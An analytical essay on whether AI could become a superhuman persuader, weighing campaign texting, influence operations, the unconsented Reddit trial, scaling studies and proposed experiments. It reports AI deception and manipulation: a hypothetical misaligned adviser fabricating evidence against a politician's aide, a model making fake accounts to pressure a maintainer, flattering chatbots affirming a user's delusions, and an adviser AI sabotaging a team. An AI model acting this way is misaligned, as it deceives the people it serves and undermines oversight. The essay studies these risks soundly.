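The hour is less impressive than it sounds, because people can do other things between texts. Still, if one in twenty of the people who kept talking changed their vote, the campaign would gain about 8 to 17 votes per 100,000 people texted on the lower figures, and 25 to 100 on Santalucia's figures. Texting all of the nearly six million people who voted in Florida in 2000 would have won roughly 500 to 6,000 votes, and Bush won the state by 537. So a campaign with a response rate of only 1.7% could decide a very close race, as long as the other side wasn't doing the same thing equally well.

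The 1.7% should also be compared with what human campaigners achieve by the same means. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) describes automated calls that began, "Hi, I'm Ashley, an artificial intelligence volunteer for Matt Diemer". Most people hung up within seconds. But the company behind the calls said that fewer than one in ten people pick up any automated call, whether the voice is human or artificial. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that ordinary political texts have little effect on turnout too. Most of the problem therefore seems to lie with unsolicited calls and texts rather than with AI. That is only a partial excuse, because a persuader good at everything would also write an opening line that more people answered.

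A low response rate can still produce many conversations. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Wisconsin voters conversed with an AI chatbot* describes a texting campaign before a state Supreme Court election, run with data from the group Defend Our Courts.

Tadepalli's search could have missed AI's contribution to messages that humans delivered. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans used a platform called Aaru to create simulated voters, ask them their opinions and predict how real voters would respond to an ad. If the simulations helped a campaign choose a better ad, viewers wouldn't know AI had been involved. The Republicans' defeat suggests the simulations didn't help them much, though they might have done worse without them.

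Some voters also choose to ask a chatbot for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Taylor, a voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from reaching the final round of a mayoral election. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city councillor. Taylor had chosen the goal herself, so this was closer to advice than to campaigning, but she gave the chatbot the attention and trust that campaigns struggle to get. A small bias in such advice could reach millions of people without anyone texting them. Parties are becoming interested in what chatbots tell voters. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* covers a study which found that chatbots explained the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats', possibly because Republicans had been more consistent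 in public.

### Fake accounts, ignored and believed

Covert propaganda is stronger evidence for Tadepalli's view, because the people behind it have few scruples. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. The first report, in May 2024, covered five operations, which OpenAI rated on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay within a single community, to 6, for campaigns that provoke a policy response or call for violence. None of the five operations scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

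Those five operations used models that are now more than two years out of date, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, so a skilful one might go unreported. But an operation that won over millions of people would be hard to hide, so the reports are decent evidence that nothing on that scale was happening at the time.

Tadepalli adds that he sees plenty of bots on social media and no sign that they persuade anyone. He mentions that the Midas Project discovered hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, and he doubts that they changed any minds. This is the weakest part of his case, because people would mistake a convincing bot for a person and so notice only the clumsy ones.

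Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. In the researchers' draft results, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Linch reports that this put the models at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an OpenAI test, paid contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and the model reached only about the 78th percentile.

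The trial was badly unethical. The users hadn't consented to take part, and the forum's rules forbade unlabelled AI comments. For some comments, the researchers had another model guess the user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. The models posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A victim of abuse could have confided in the fake counsellor. The researchers told the moderators about the trial only after it had finished. The moderators made it public in April 2025, and the researchers then dropped their plans to publish.

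Linch argues that the dishonesty makes the trial more realistic, because anyone who uses AI for sinister purposes will probably also be unethical and unfair. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but the dishonesty also makes the comparison with human persuaders harder to interpret. An invented life story that fits the argument perfectly is a big advantage, and a human willing to lie might have gained from it too. We also learn little from the trial about how to get people to listen in the first place, because r/ChangeMyView users have asked strangers to argue with them.

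### Where that leaves AI among human persuaders

In October 2026, the research organisation Forethought published Linch's best guess that AI is between the median person and the median professional in their own trade at persuasion in the wide sense. The experiments point to the upper end of that range or beyond it. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small effects outside experiments, but is moderately uncertain and notes that persuasion is harder to measure than hacking or mathematics. Researchers may also have underestimated the models, because they can't ethically push them as far as a swindler would.

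Linch's estimate reflects both how well AI persuades and how often it gets the chance, so a very persuasive system with few listeners would still rate low. The range seems reasonable for AI's present influence, but it is probably too low for how well AI persuades once somebody is listening.

Simon's main reason for caution is that getting people's attention is hard, and he thinks changing a view they already hold is even harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving of between a quarter and a half is tiny compared with the difference in cost between an hour of a canvasser's time and an hour of a chatbot's, because reaching people accounts for most of the expense and AI does little to reduce it.

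### Months of contact instead of minutes

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, argued in 2021 that time with a person matters more than clever messages. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, she found no clear examples of an easy way to influence large numbers of people. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning from one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017. Like Mercier, she thought people were hard to sway, at least through brief contact with someone they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, though it is hard to measure. Each of them has time for only a few people, whereas an AI could keep millions company. It might therefore change a great many opinions even if it were no more persuasive than a charismatic, opinionated spouse.

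Barnes points out that such a persuader wouldn't need to change anyone permanently in one conversation, as long as people trust it and come back before the effect wears off. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's attitude by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift is left a month later, about as much as in the 2025 experiments. With one conversation a month, the shift would climb towards 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a week, nearly 80% would be left each time, and the shift would climb towards 49 points. Both figures assume that every conversation works as well as the first, which is generous, because Claude's success with the quiz-takers studied by Schoenegger and colleagues declined.

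Barnes imagined two products that could have this kind of influence. One is a companion designed for a particular person, who has an even chance of being emotionally attached to it after some months. The other is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that people also trust it on questions they can't check, and eventually let it summarise the news for them. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 15% to something stronger, an AI with an even chance of becoming a person's most trusted source despite a warning that it might be lying. She called all these numbers "very made-up".

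People do become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users (about 1.2 million of 800 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 participants, those who used a chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

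None of this shows that people who are attached to a chatbot adopt its opinions, as Barnes's argument requires. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people companion chatbots with different political views and comparing the people's opinions a year later. They would need informed consent, and participants who knew what the study was about might be more guarded than ordinary users.

Much of what people say about chatbots and delusions is still allegation. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions, but a complaint gives only one side's account. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was around 560,000 people in October 2025. The estimate includes everyone with such signs, whatever the cause. Some would have become ill anyway, and mania may well lead a person to stay up all night writing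 to a chatbot.

The evidence of what a chatbot wrote is better in the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose conversations with ChatGPT the New York Times examined in 2025. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT assured him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and it told him that it was. He stopped believing it after he consulted Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot. Brooks later sued OpenAI, but the transcript does not settle whether the company is legally responsible for harm to him.

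Brooks's story fits Barnes's view that long contact and trust matter more than any single message. But the delusion grew out of his own questions, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT was trying to make him believe it. Barnes thought it much harder to instil a particular belief than one of the "natural" delusions that occur in some illnesses. Cases like Brooks's are evidence that a chatbot that agrees with people can strengthen the false ideas they bring to it, but only slight evidence that an AI could lead people to a conclusion it had chosen.

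Barnes also predicted that companies would produce systems like this by accident, because a model trained on customers' approval will learn to tell them what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Getting attention and trust

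A persuader has to get someone's attention and trust before it can win them over, so its chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(listens) × P(trusts, having listened) × P(persuaded, having listened and trusted).

In the laboratory experiments, researchers recruited people who would listen, and trust came more easily because participants had little reason to suspect fraud. An AI that is twice as persuasive as a human in conversation but gets a hearing half as often is no better overall. AI's success in experiments is therefore compatible with its poor results in the midterms.

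Greater intelligence would help a persuader get attention, up to a point. A more intelligent system could write better opening lines, pick the right moment, or approach someone through a friend. It could also invent supporters. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. But persuaders compete for people's limited time. If every campaign had a brilliant system writing its texts, voters might delete more of them. Phones that block unknown senders will also block texts from those senders however well they are written.

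Intelligence probably helps more with trust, because a more capable system would be right more often about things people can check. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, also expects people to trust models less if made-up facts corrupt the models. That would be a safeguard against a persuader that lies all the time, provided that people find out, but much less of one against a persuader that lied only once, when it mattered.

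AI advisers to governments and firms don't have to win attention, because an official who asks one for advice every morning has already decided to listen. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman rather than an adviser. It will usually be in their interest to believe a good adviser, and they may never notice the one occasion when it isn't.

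In the post's main example, an AI wants a politician to believe that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI accuses the adviser. A think tank's report, constituents' emails and a remark by the politician's chief of staff support the accusation, but the AI has shaped or fabricated much of this evidence. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find. The author thinks an AI in this position could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, though not that 1 + 1 = 3.

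Governments have begun to give AI this kind of access. The post notes that in January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. It also notes that a senior American general said he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". Legislators' staff use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. This is good evidence that officials pay attention to AI, but weaker evidence that they would dismiss a colleague on its word, since someone who has a chatbot summarise a bill can still read the bill.

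The scenario also assumes that the AI is trying to deceive people and that the government has taken no precautions. The human adviser would presumably defend himself, and he might have an AI of his own. The author replies that the politician could treat the adviser's defence as one argument against many, and that officials who distrust their AI will work more slowly than rivals who don't. The second point seems right for routine work, where checking everything takes a lot of time, but a politician rarely has to dismiss a trusted colleague the same day. He has time to ask where each piece of evidence came from, and might discover that his several sources were really one.

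The post also suggests precautions for governments. They could use several AI systems with conflicting goals and put each in a position to expose the others' lies, though the author warns that the systems might collude. They could also avoid giving all copies of one system a large shared memory. Without it, the copy that advises the politician would have more trouble keeping its story consistent with that of the copy that drafts his chief of staff's memos.

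## What can be inferred about a system nobody has met

Everyone in this dispute has to extrapolate, because there is no transhuman persuader to test. How far depends on the persuader's ability and the listener's resistance, meaning how hard it is to get a particular listener to agree to a particular request. Resistance is higher when the listener would have to give up more to agree, is on guard, or has already decided to refuse. The table shows where there is evidence.

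| | Persuader within the human range | Persuader somewhat better than the best humans | Transhuman persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resistance (a volunteer's opinion, part of a £1 bonus) | Thousands of measured conversations | Thousands of measured conversations, all by text | Nothing |
| Medium resistance (a vote, a resolve to refuse in a game) | Campaign studies and a few role-played games | Very little | Nothing |
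| High resistance (savings, freedom or life, with the listener on guard) | Histories of swindlers and cults | Nothing measured | Nothing |

Both scales are simplifications, since a persuader can be excellent at policy arguments and hopeless at selling cars. But they show that nearly all the careful measurements are in the top left-hand cell, while the middle version of the claim is mostly about the bottom right-hand one.

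Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support for the first of the 2025 conversation experiments, because an opinion that nearly everyone shares can move in only one direction. Volunteers are also much easier to recruit for a chat about housing than for a test of whether a machine can persuade them to give up their savings.

Some listeners in the 2026 experiments initially opposed the persuader's position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that 48% of them supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. This doesn't show that the AI overcame strong resistance, because these listeners had only marked the opposing side of a scale. They hadn't resolved to keep that view, and they lost nothing by changing it.

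### Whether bigger and newer models persuade better

One way to extrapolate along the ability scale is to measure how persuasiveness has grown as models have grown. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, did this with 24 language models and 25,982 American adults. Each participant read one message of 150 to 250 words about a policy, or no message at all, and then rated the policy. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. If N is that number, the average attitude shift in points was roughly

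5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9 billion).

A model ten times as large as another shifted attitudes by about 2.9 points more. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers, and some models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the largest.

A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better than this formula, and the two were almost equally good at predicting the results of models left out of the calculation. But for a model a hundred times the size of the largest ones, which the researchers assumed had 300 billion parameters, the formula predicts a gain of 5.8 points and the flatter curve only 1.25.

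Part of the slope may have little to do with persuasion. Some of the small models couldn't reliably write a coherent message that stayed on the subject and argued for the right side. When the researchers adjusted for this, the advantage of larger models shrank. The best models already had perfect scores for coherence, which explains why the curve might flatten. But this also means the experiment mostly compared incompetent writers with competent ones, so we can't infer much from it about the difference between a competent writer and a mind far beyond any human's.

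In the 2025 experiments on conversations, each tenfold increase in computing power went with about 1.6 extra points. The gain was 1.8 points among models that the researchers had given identical later training, but only 0.3 (plausible range −1.2 to 1.9) among models as their developers released them. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, going from GPT-4o's 11.8 points to 50 would take about 24 such increases. Nobody will ever build that, so if size were the only way to improve, today's systems would already be close to the practical limit.

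Models can also be made more persuasive without being made larger. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change the listener's mind most. When it picked the best of a few drafts from a small model at each turn, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model from August 2024. Based on the trend, a gain of that size would otherwise take roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers think a method that wasn't limited to choosing among a few drafts would probably do better.

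Newer models may also be more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments from August and November 2025 with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. The second tested newer models, but it isn't directly comparable because in that one the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view.

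Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a baseline. The table shows how much further the other companies' models moved people than Grok 4 did, averaged over the two issues.

| Company | Lead over Grok 4 in August (points) | Lead over Grok 4 in November (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | −0.4 (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 (GPT-5) |
| Google | 1.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 3.1 (Gemini 3) |

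All three leads grew, as they would if newer models were better persuaders. But chance could easily move any of these figures by two or three points, and the Google model in the first experiment was a smaller, cheaper one, so this is only weak evidence of progress.

A model's instructions can affect its persuasiveness more than its generation does. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 moved people by 20.4 points when told simply to persuade, but by only 11.0 when told to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025. The 2026 contests against experts used the information strategy with every model, including GPT-5.4, so the results may understate how persuasive some of the models are. Researchers who test a new system with the instructions that worked best for an old one can mistake the effect of poor instructions for a limit on persuasion.

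AI's persuasiveness has still improved much less than some of its other abilities. Chen and colleagues cite scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted people's attitudes by 8.6 points, and AI in the 2026 experiments, which used different issues, shifted them by about 13. The units aren't comparable, but anyone who expects persuasiveness to keep pace with general intelligence has to explain why it has lagged until now.

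Experiments with AI listeners can create a larger gap in ability than any experiment on people, but their results conflict. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models were better at persuading one small model. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), increasing the persuader from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters made little difference when the listener stayed the same, and sometimes made the persuader slightly less persuasive. The most persuadable listener in the second paper was neither the smallest nor the largest, perhaps because a listener has to understand an argument to respond to it. Nobody knows whether people would show either pattern.

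### What happened in chess and Go

Confident predictions about what machines would never do are another kind of evidence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post, uses the history of chess as a warning. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0, adding, "I'd stake my life on it." Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the 1997 rematch, which he had entered thinking, "I will beat the machine, whatever happens."

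Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, followed the same course. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2016, nineteen years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4–1. Lee had expected to win by 5–0 or 4–1.

Levy's prediction proved right in 1978, and he correctly predicted the winner in 1996. That record gave him good reason to feel confident, but it was based on weaker programs, so he could infer little from it about the next one. People who have found every chatbot easy to resist can likewise infer little about a far more intelligent system.

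But this history is also a selection of failed predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. So confident people have been wrong in both directions. The precedents are a good reason to distrust a "never" based on experience with weaker machines, but we can't infer from them which of the remaining human abilities machines will surpass.

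Another difference between chess and persuasion is that everyone knew better chess than Kasparov's was possible, because he made mistakes. Forecasters disagreed about whether a machine would play it. With persuasion, people also disagree about how much better than the best humans anything could be.

The forum post was a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they had argued that games give people misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They think machines dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, unlike most areas of life. They also compare AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades because every improvement required cautious trials on real roads. A system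 that has to practise persuasion on real people is more like the self-driving car.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that speed doesn't explain AI's success at proving theorems or predicting the shapes of proteins. It says human efforts to predict protein shapes had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This answers the claim about speed well, but the claim about practice less well. A computer can check a proof, and laboratories had already worked out the shapes of many proteins. To find out whether an argument changes minds, somebody has to try it on people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did 56,283 times. That is possible, but slow compared with AlphaZero's games.

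### Machines that search for human weaknesses

A program could instead do much of its practice on an imitation of people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this with three simple tasks in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to predict what people would do in each task, then had a second program, the adversary, practise on that network until it learned to steer the network's choices. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

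In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares for a possible reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward, with the goal of making people prefer one particular square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often. The researchers trained the imitation on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157, who chose the target square 70% of the time instead of the 50% one might expect.

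The adversary did this by putting rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that one. If someone tried the other square, found nothing and was about to switch back, the adversary placed a reward on the target square.

Like the judge who hears about only one of twenty forensic tests, these people drew a reasonable conclusion from evidence that somebody else had selected. The target square did give a reward more often on the occasions when they chose it, and they couldn't see the rewards they had missed.

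In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. With the adversary, they made an average of 11.7 errors instead of 9.5. The effect is small, but the adversary could only change the order of the 350 shapes and could not see how anyone responded.

The last task, which involved trust, is the closest to a swindle. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units of money and could send any amount to a partner. The researchers tripled whatever the investor sent, and the partner decided how much to give back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at the start, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Nobody had programmed it to build up trust and then exploit it. Another adversary, trained to make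 the two players' earnings equal, reduced the gap between them, so the same method can also make outcomes fairer.

Dezfouli and colleagues provide good evidence that a machine can learn to steer people without being told their weaknesses, and can do most of that learning without interacting with people. But in the task with the squares, the adversary steered the imitation to the target 76.4% of the time, more often than it steered people. An adversary pushes its victim into unusual situations, where the imitation has little data and may behave quite differently from a person. Conversation would make this problem much worse, because people can respond in far more ways than choosing "left" or "right". A persuader that practised only on simulated gatekeepers might learn to persuade them without learning to persuade real ones.

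These participants also had no particular reason to resist, so the study belongs in the top row of the table. But it suggests that a persuader might reach the lower rows by earning people's trust before asking them to make a sacrifice.

Later work has brought the method closer to giving advice. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI that advises a team of people over 25 rounds and tries to lower their score in 15 of them. It repeatedly estimates how much influence it has and uses that estimate to plan its answers, in one version by simulating the rest of the game. Other researchers modelled how people use the explanations that AI systems give for their recommendations, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions, often without the participants noticing anything wrong.

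### A prediction that could turn out to be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that evidence could refute, which is unusual in this dispute. They wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

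Their reason is that both tasks contain a lot of "irreducible error", meaning that much of the outcome depends on chance that no amount of skill can remove. They think trained humans are already close to that limit. On this view, swindlers can and do talk people into harming themselves, but a machine couldn't do it much better than a good team of swindlers.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that both predictions are "already being falsified". On persuasion, it cites the experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-persuaded humans in online debates when it had personal information about its opponents. It also cites suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a chatbot companion.

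None of this refutes the prediction. Participants in the debates lost nothing by changing their minds. The other cases involve terrible losses, but they include no comparison with trained humans, and it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. When the man who went after the Queen told his chatbot that he was an assassin, it said it was impressed. That reply was dangerous, but it encouraged an idea he already had when the conversation began.

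Small donations don't test it either. In an earlier evaluation, a chatbot tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies to the 2026 experiment with Save the Children. Someone who gives a charity 50p after hearing how it uses the money has given something up, but probably hasn't acted against their interests in any worrying sense.

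A better test is Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, where people could lose part of a reward if Claude talked them into a wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction because those persuaders were ordinary people without training and the losses were tiny.

The prediction also needs clearer terms. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they haven't settled how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as "limited patience". This matters because the AI in the 2026 experiments lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. If the prediction allows for such limitations, an AI could win simply by never getting tired and the prediction would still hold, but a listener persuaded to give up her savings would be harmed just the same.

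"Against their own self-interest" is just as hard to define. If a woman gives a stranger her house, a sceptic can say that she must have wanted to, and then no evidence could refute the prediction. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the opposite difficulty, because a trusted adviser's one harmful request may look exactly like the helpful ones. A fair test therefore has to define a loss in advance, instead of asking people afterwards.

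We may find out sooner whether the prediction about forecasting holds. The forum post cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute showing language models ahead of the median member of the public and about 20% behind the best human forecasters, whom they will likely match by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't forecast meaningfully better than trained humans, so a tie wouldn't refute them. A clear win for AI would refute that prediction and weaken their general argument that humans are near the limit in tasks like these, but it wouldn't show that people are easy to persuade.

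### Experiments that would separate the views

Suppose researchers give each participant £200, which they can keep if they don't press a certain button for a month. They explain that a persuader will try to get them to press it and may lie, and that pressing it will cost them the money and benefit nobody. They then randomly assign participants to an AI, to a team of professional persuaders with a library of prepared text, or to no persuader at all.

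This would avoid the trouble with donations, because there is no good reason to press the button. It would also match the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. The researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 10%. If everybody held out, each group would cost £86,000, which is a lot for a university department but very little for an AI company.

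The warning would need careful wording. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think their partner is a machine, so telling participants that they face an AI might weaken their resistance, while telling them that the AI is trying to get their money might strengthen it. Researchers could give the two warnings to separate groups and see which has the larger effect.

Experiments should also record how the AI tries to persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that existing experiments don't track how often models use manipulative tactics, or whether those tactics go with changes in what people believe and do. If an AI fails because it refuses to lie, that result reflects its training, and a version without that training might succeed.

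A longer experiment could test trust by giving some participants an AI adviser for six months. The adviser would give them consistently good advice about small sums of money, then recommend a savings account for their study payment that was plainly worse than another on offer. Other participants would meet the adviser only on that last day. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, four good answers were enough for an AI to gain considerable trust from people who learned the correct answers afterwards. Six months might produce much more trust, or give people time to learn when to check the advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans* lists repeated conversations and higher stakes among the questions it leaves open.

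Ethics limits what these experiments can test. Participants must give informed consent, which warns them, so researchers can't ethically test what a persuader could do to someone who doesn't know it is trying to influence them. The secret trial on Reddit attempted this without asking for consent. Researchers also can let a volunteer lose £200 she received that morning, but not her house, and people are often more careless with a windfall than with their savings. The bottom row of the table is therefore likely to stay nearly empty, however good the experiments become.

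A successful experiment could also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't allow researchers to share most transcripts of the 2026 conversations, partly because they contain personal information and partly because transcripts that show how much each listener's views changed could help someone train a system to persuade people. If a system ever did persuade most forewarned people to give up something valuable, others would have reason to steal the record of how it did so.

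Narayanan and Kapoor expect that society's reluctance to allow experiments on people will also slow AI down. They are probably right about an AI that has to ask permission. But companies already train chatbots on users' reactions, learning what pleases people from millions of conversations that nobody thinks of as experiments.

The two sides should expect different results from these tests, though perhaps not from today's systems. Tadepalli sees almost no sign of AI persuasion in the world. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, agrees that today's AI is within the human range, but thinks it is reasonably likely to go well beyond the best humans in the near future. Both could expect today's systems to get very few people to press the button. As new models come out, AI's success rate should stay close to that of a well-equipped human team if Narayanan and Kapoor are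 right, and rise above it if Linch is right. Anyone who thinks the danger lies in trusted advisers should expect problems to appear in the savings account test well before the button test.

### Why failures and successes count differently

If today's best system tried the button experiment on a hundred people and none of them pressed it, its true success rate would probably be below 3%. (The usual rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of attempts.) That would be useful to know about today's system, but it would be weak evidence about a transhuman one, because people who fear a transhuman persuader also expect today's systems to fail. People's failure to think of persuasive words is weak evidence for the same reason.

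A success is much better evidence about stronger systems than a failure is, because a more capable system could use the same words that worked for the weaker one. If one person pressed the button, that would refute the claim that no forewarned person would ever give up real money to a machine for nothing. The few wins in the role-played games already count against similar claims about human persuaders. But even a 10% success rate would leave open whether any system could persuade most people, or persuade them to do something far worse than lose £200.

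This asymmetry could become an excuse. Someone who answers every failure with "wait for the next model" holds a view that no experiment can disprove. Repeated failures should count against that view, as long as the models are getting more capable. Suppose each new generation of models would have a 30% chance of doing noticeably better than the last if a transhuman system could persuade most people, and no chance if it could not. If it could, the chance of five generations with no improvement would be 0.7^5, or about 17%. After seeing five such generations, someone who began 50% confident that it could should drop to about 14%. The 30% is invented, and the two sides would mainly be arguing about that number, but they could at least agree on one before seeing the results.

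The choice of measure matters here too. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. Anyone who counted only wins against the world champion would have seen no progress for another decade, although the programs were getting steadily stronger. Counting only the people who press the button could hide progress in the same way. Researchers could also ask those who held out how close they came to giving in. Alexei came close several times before he won his game.
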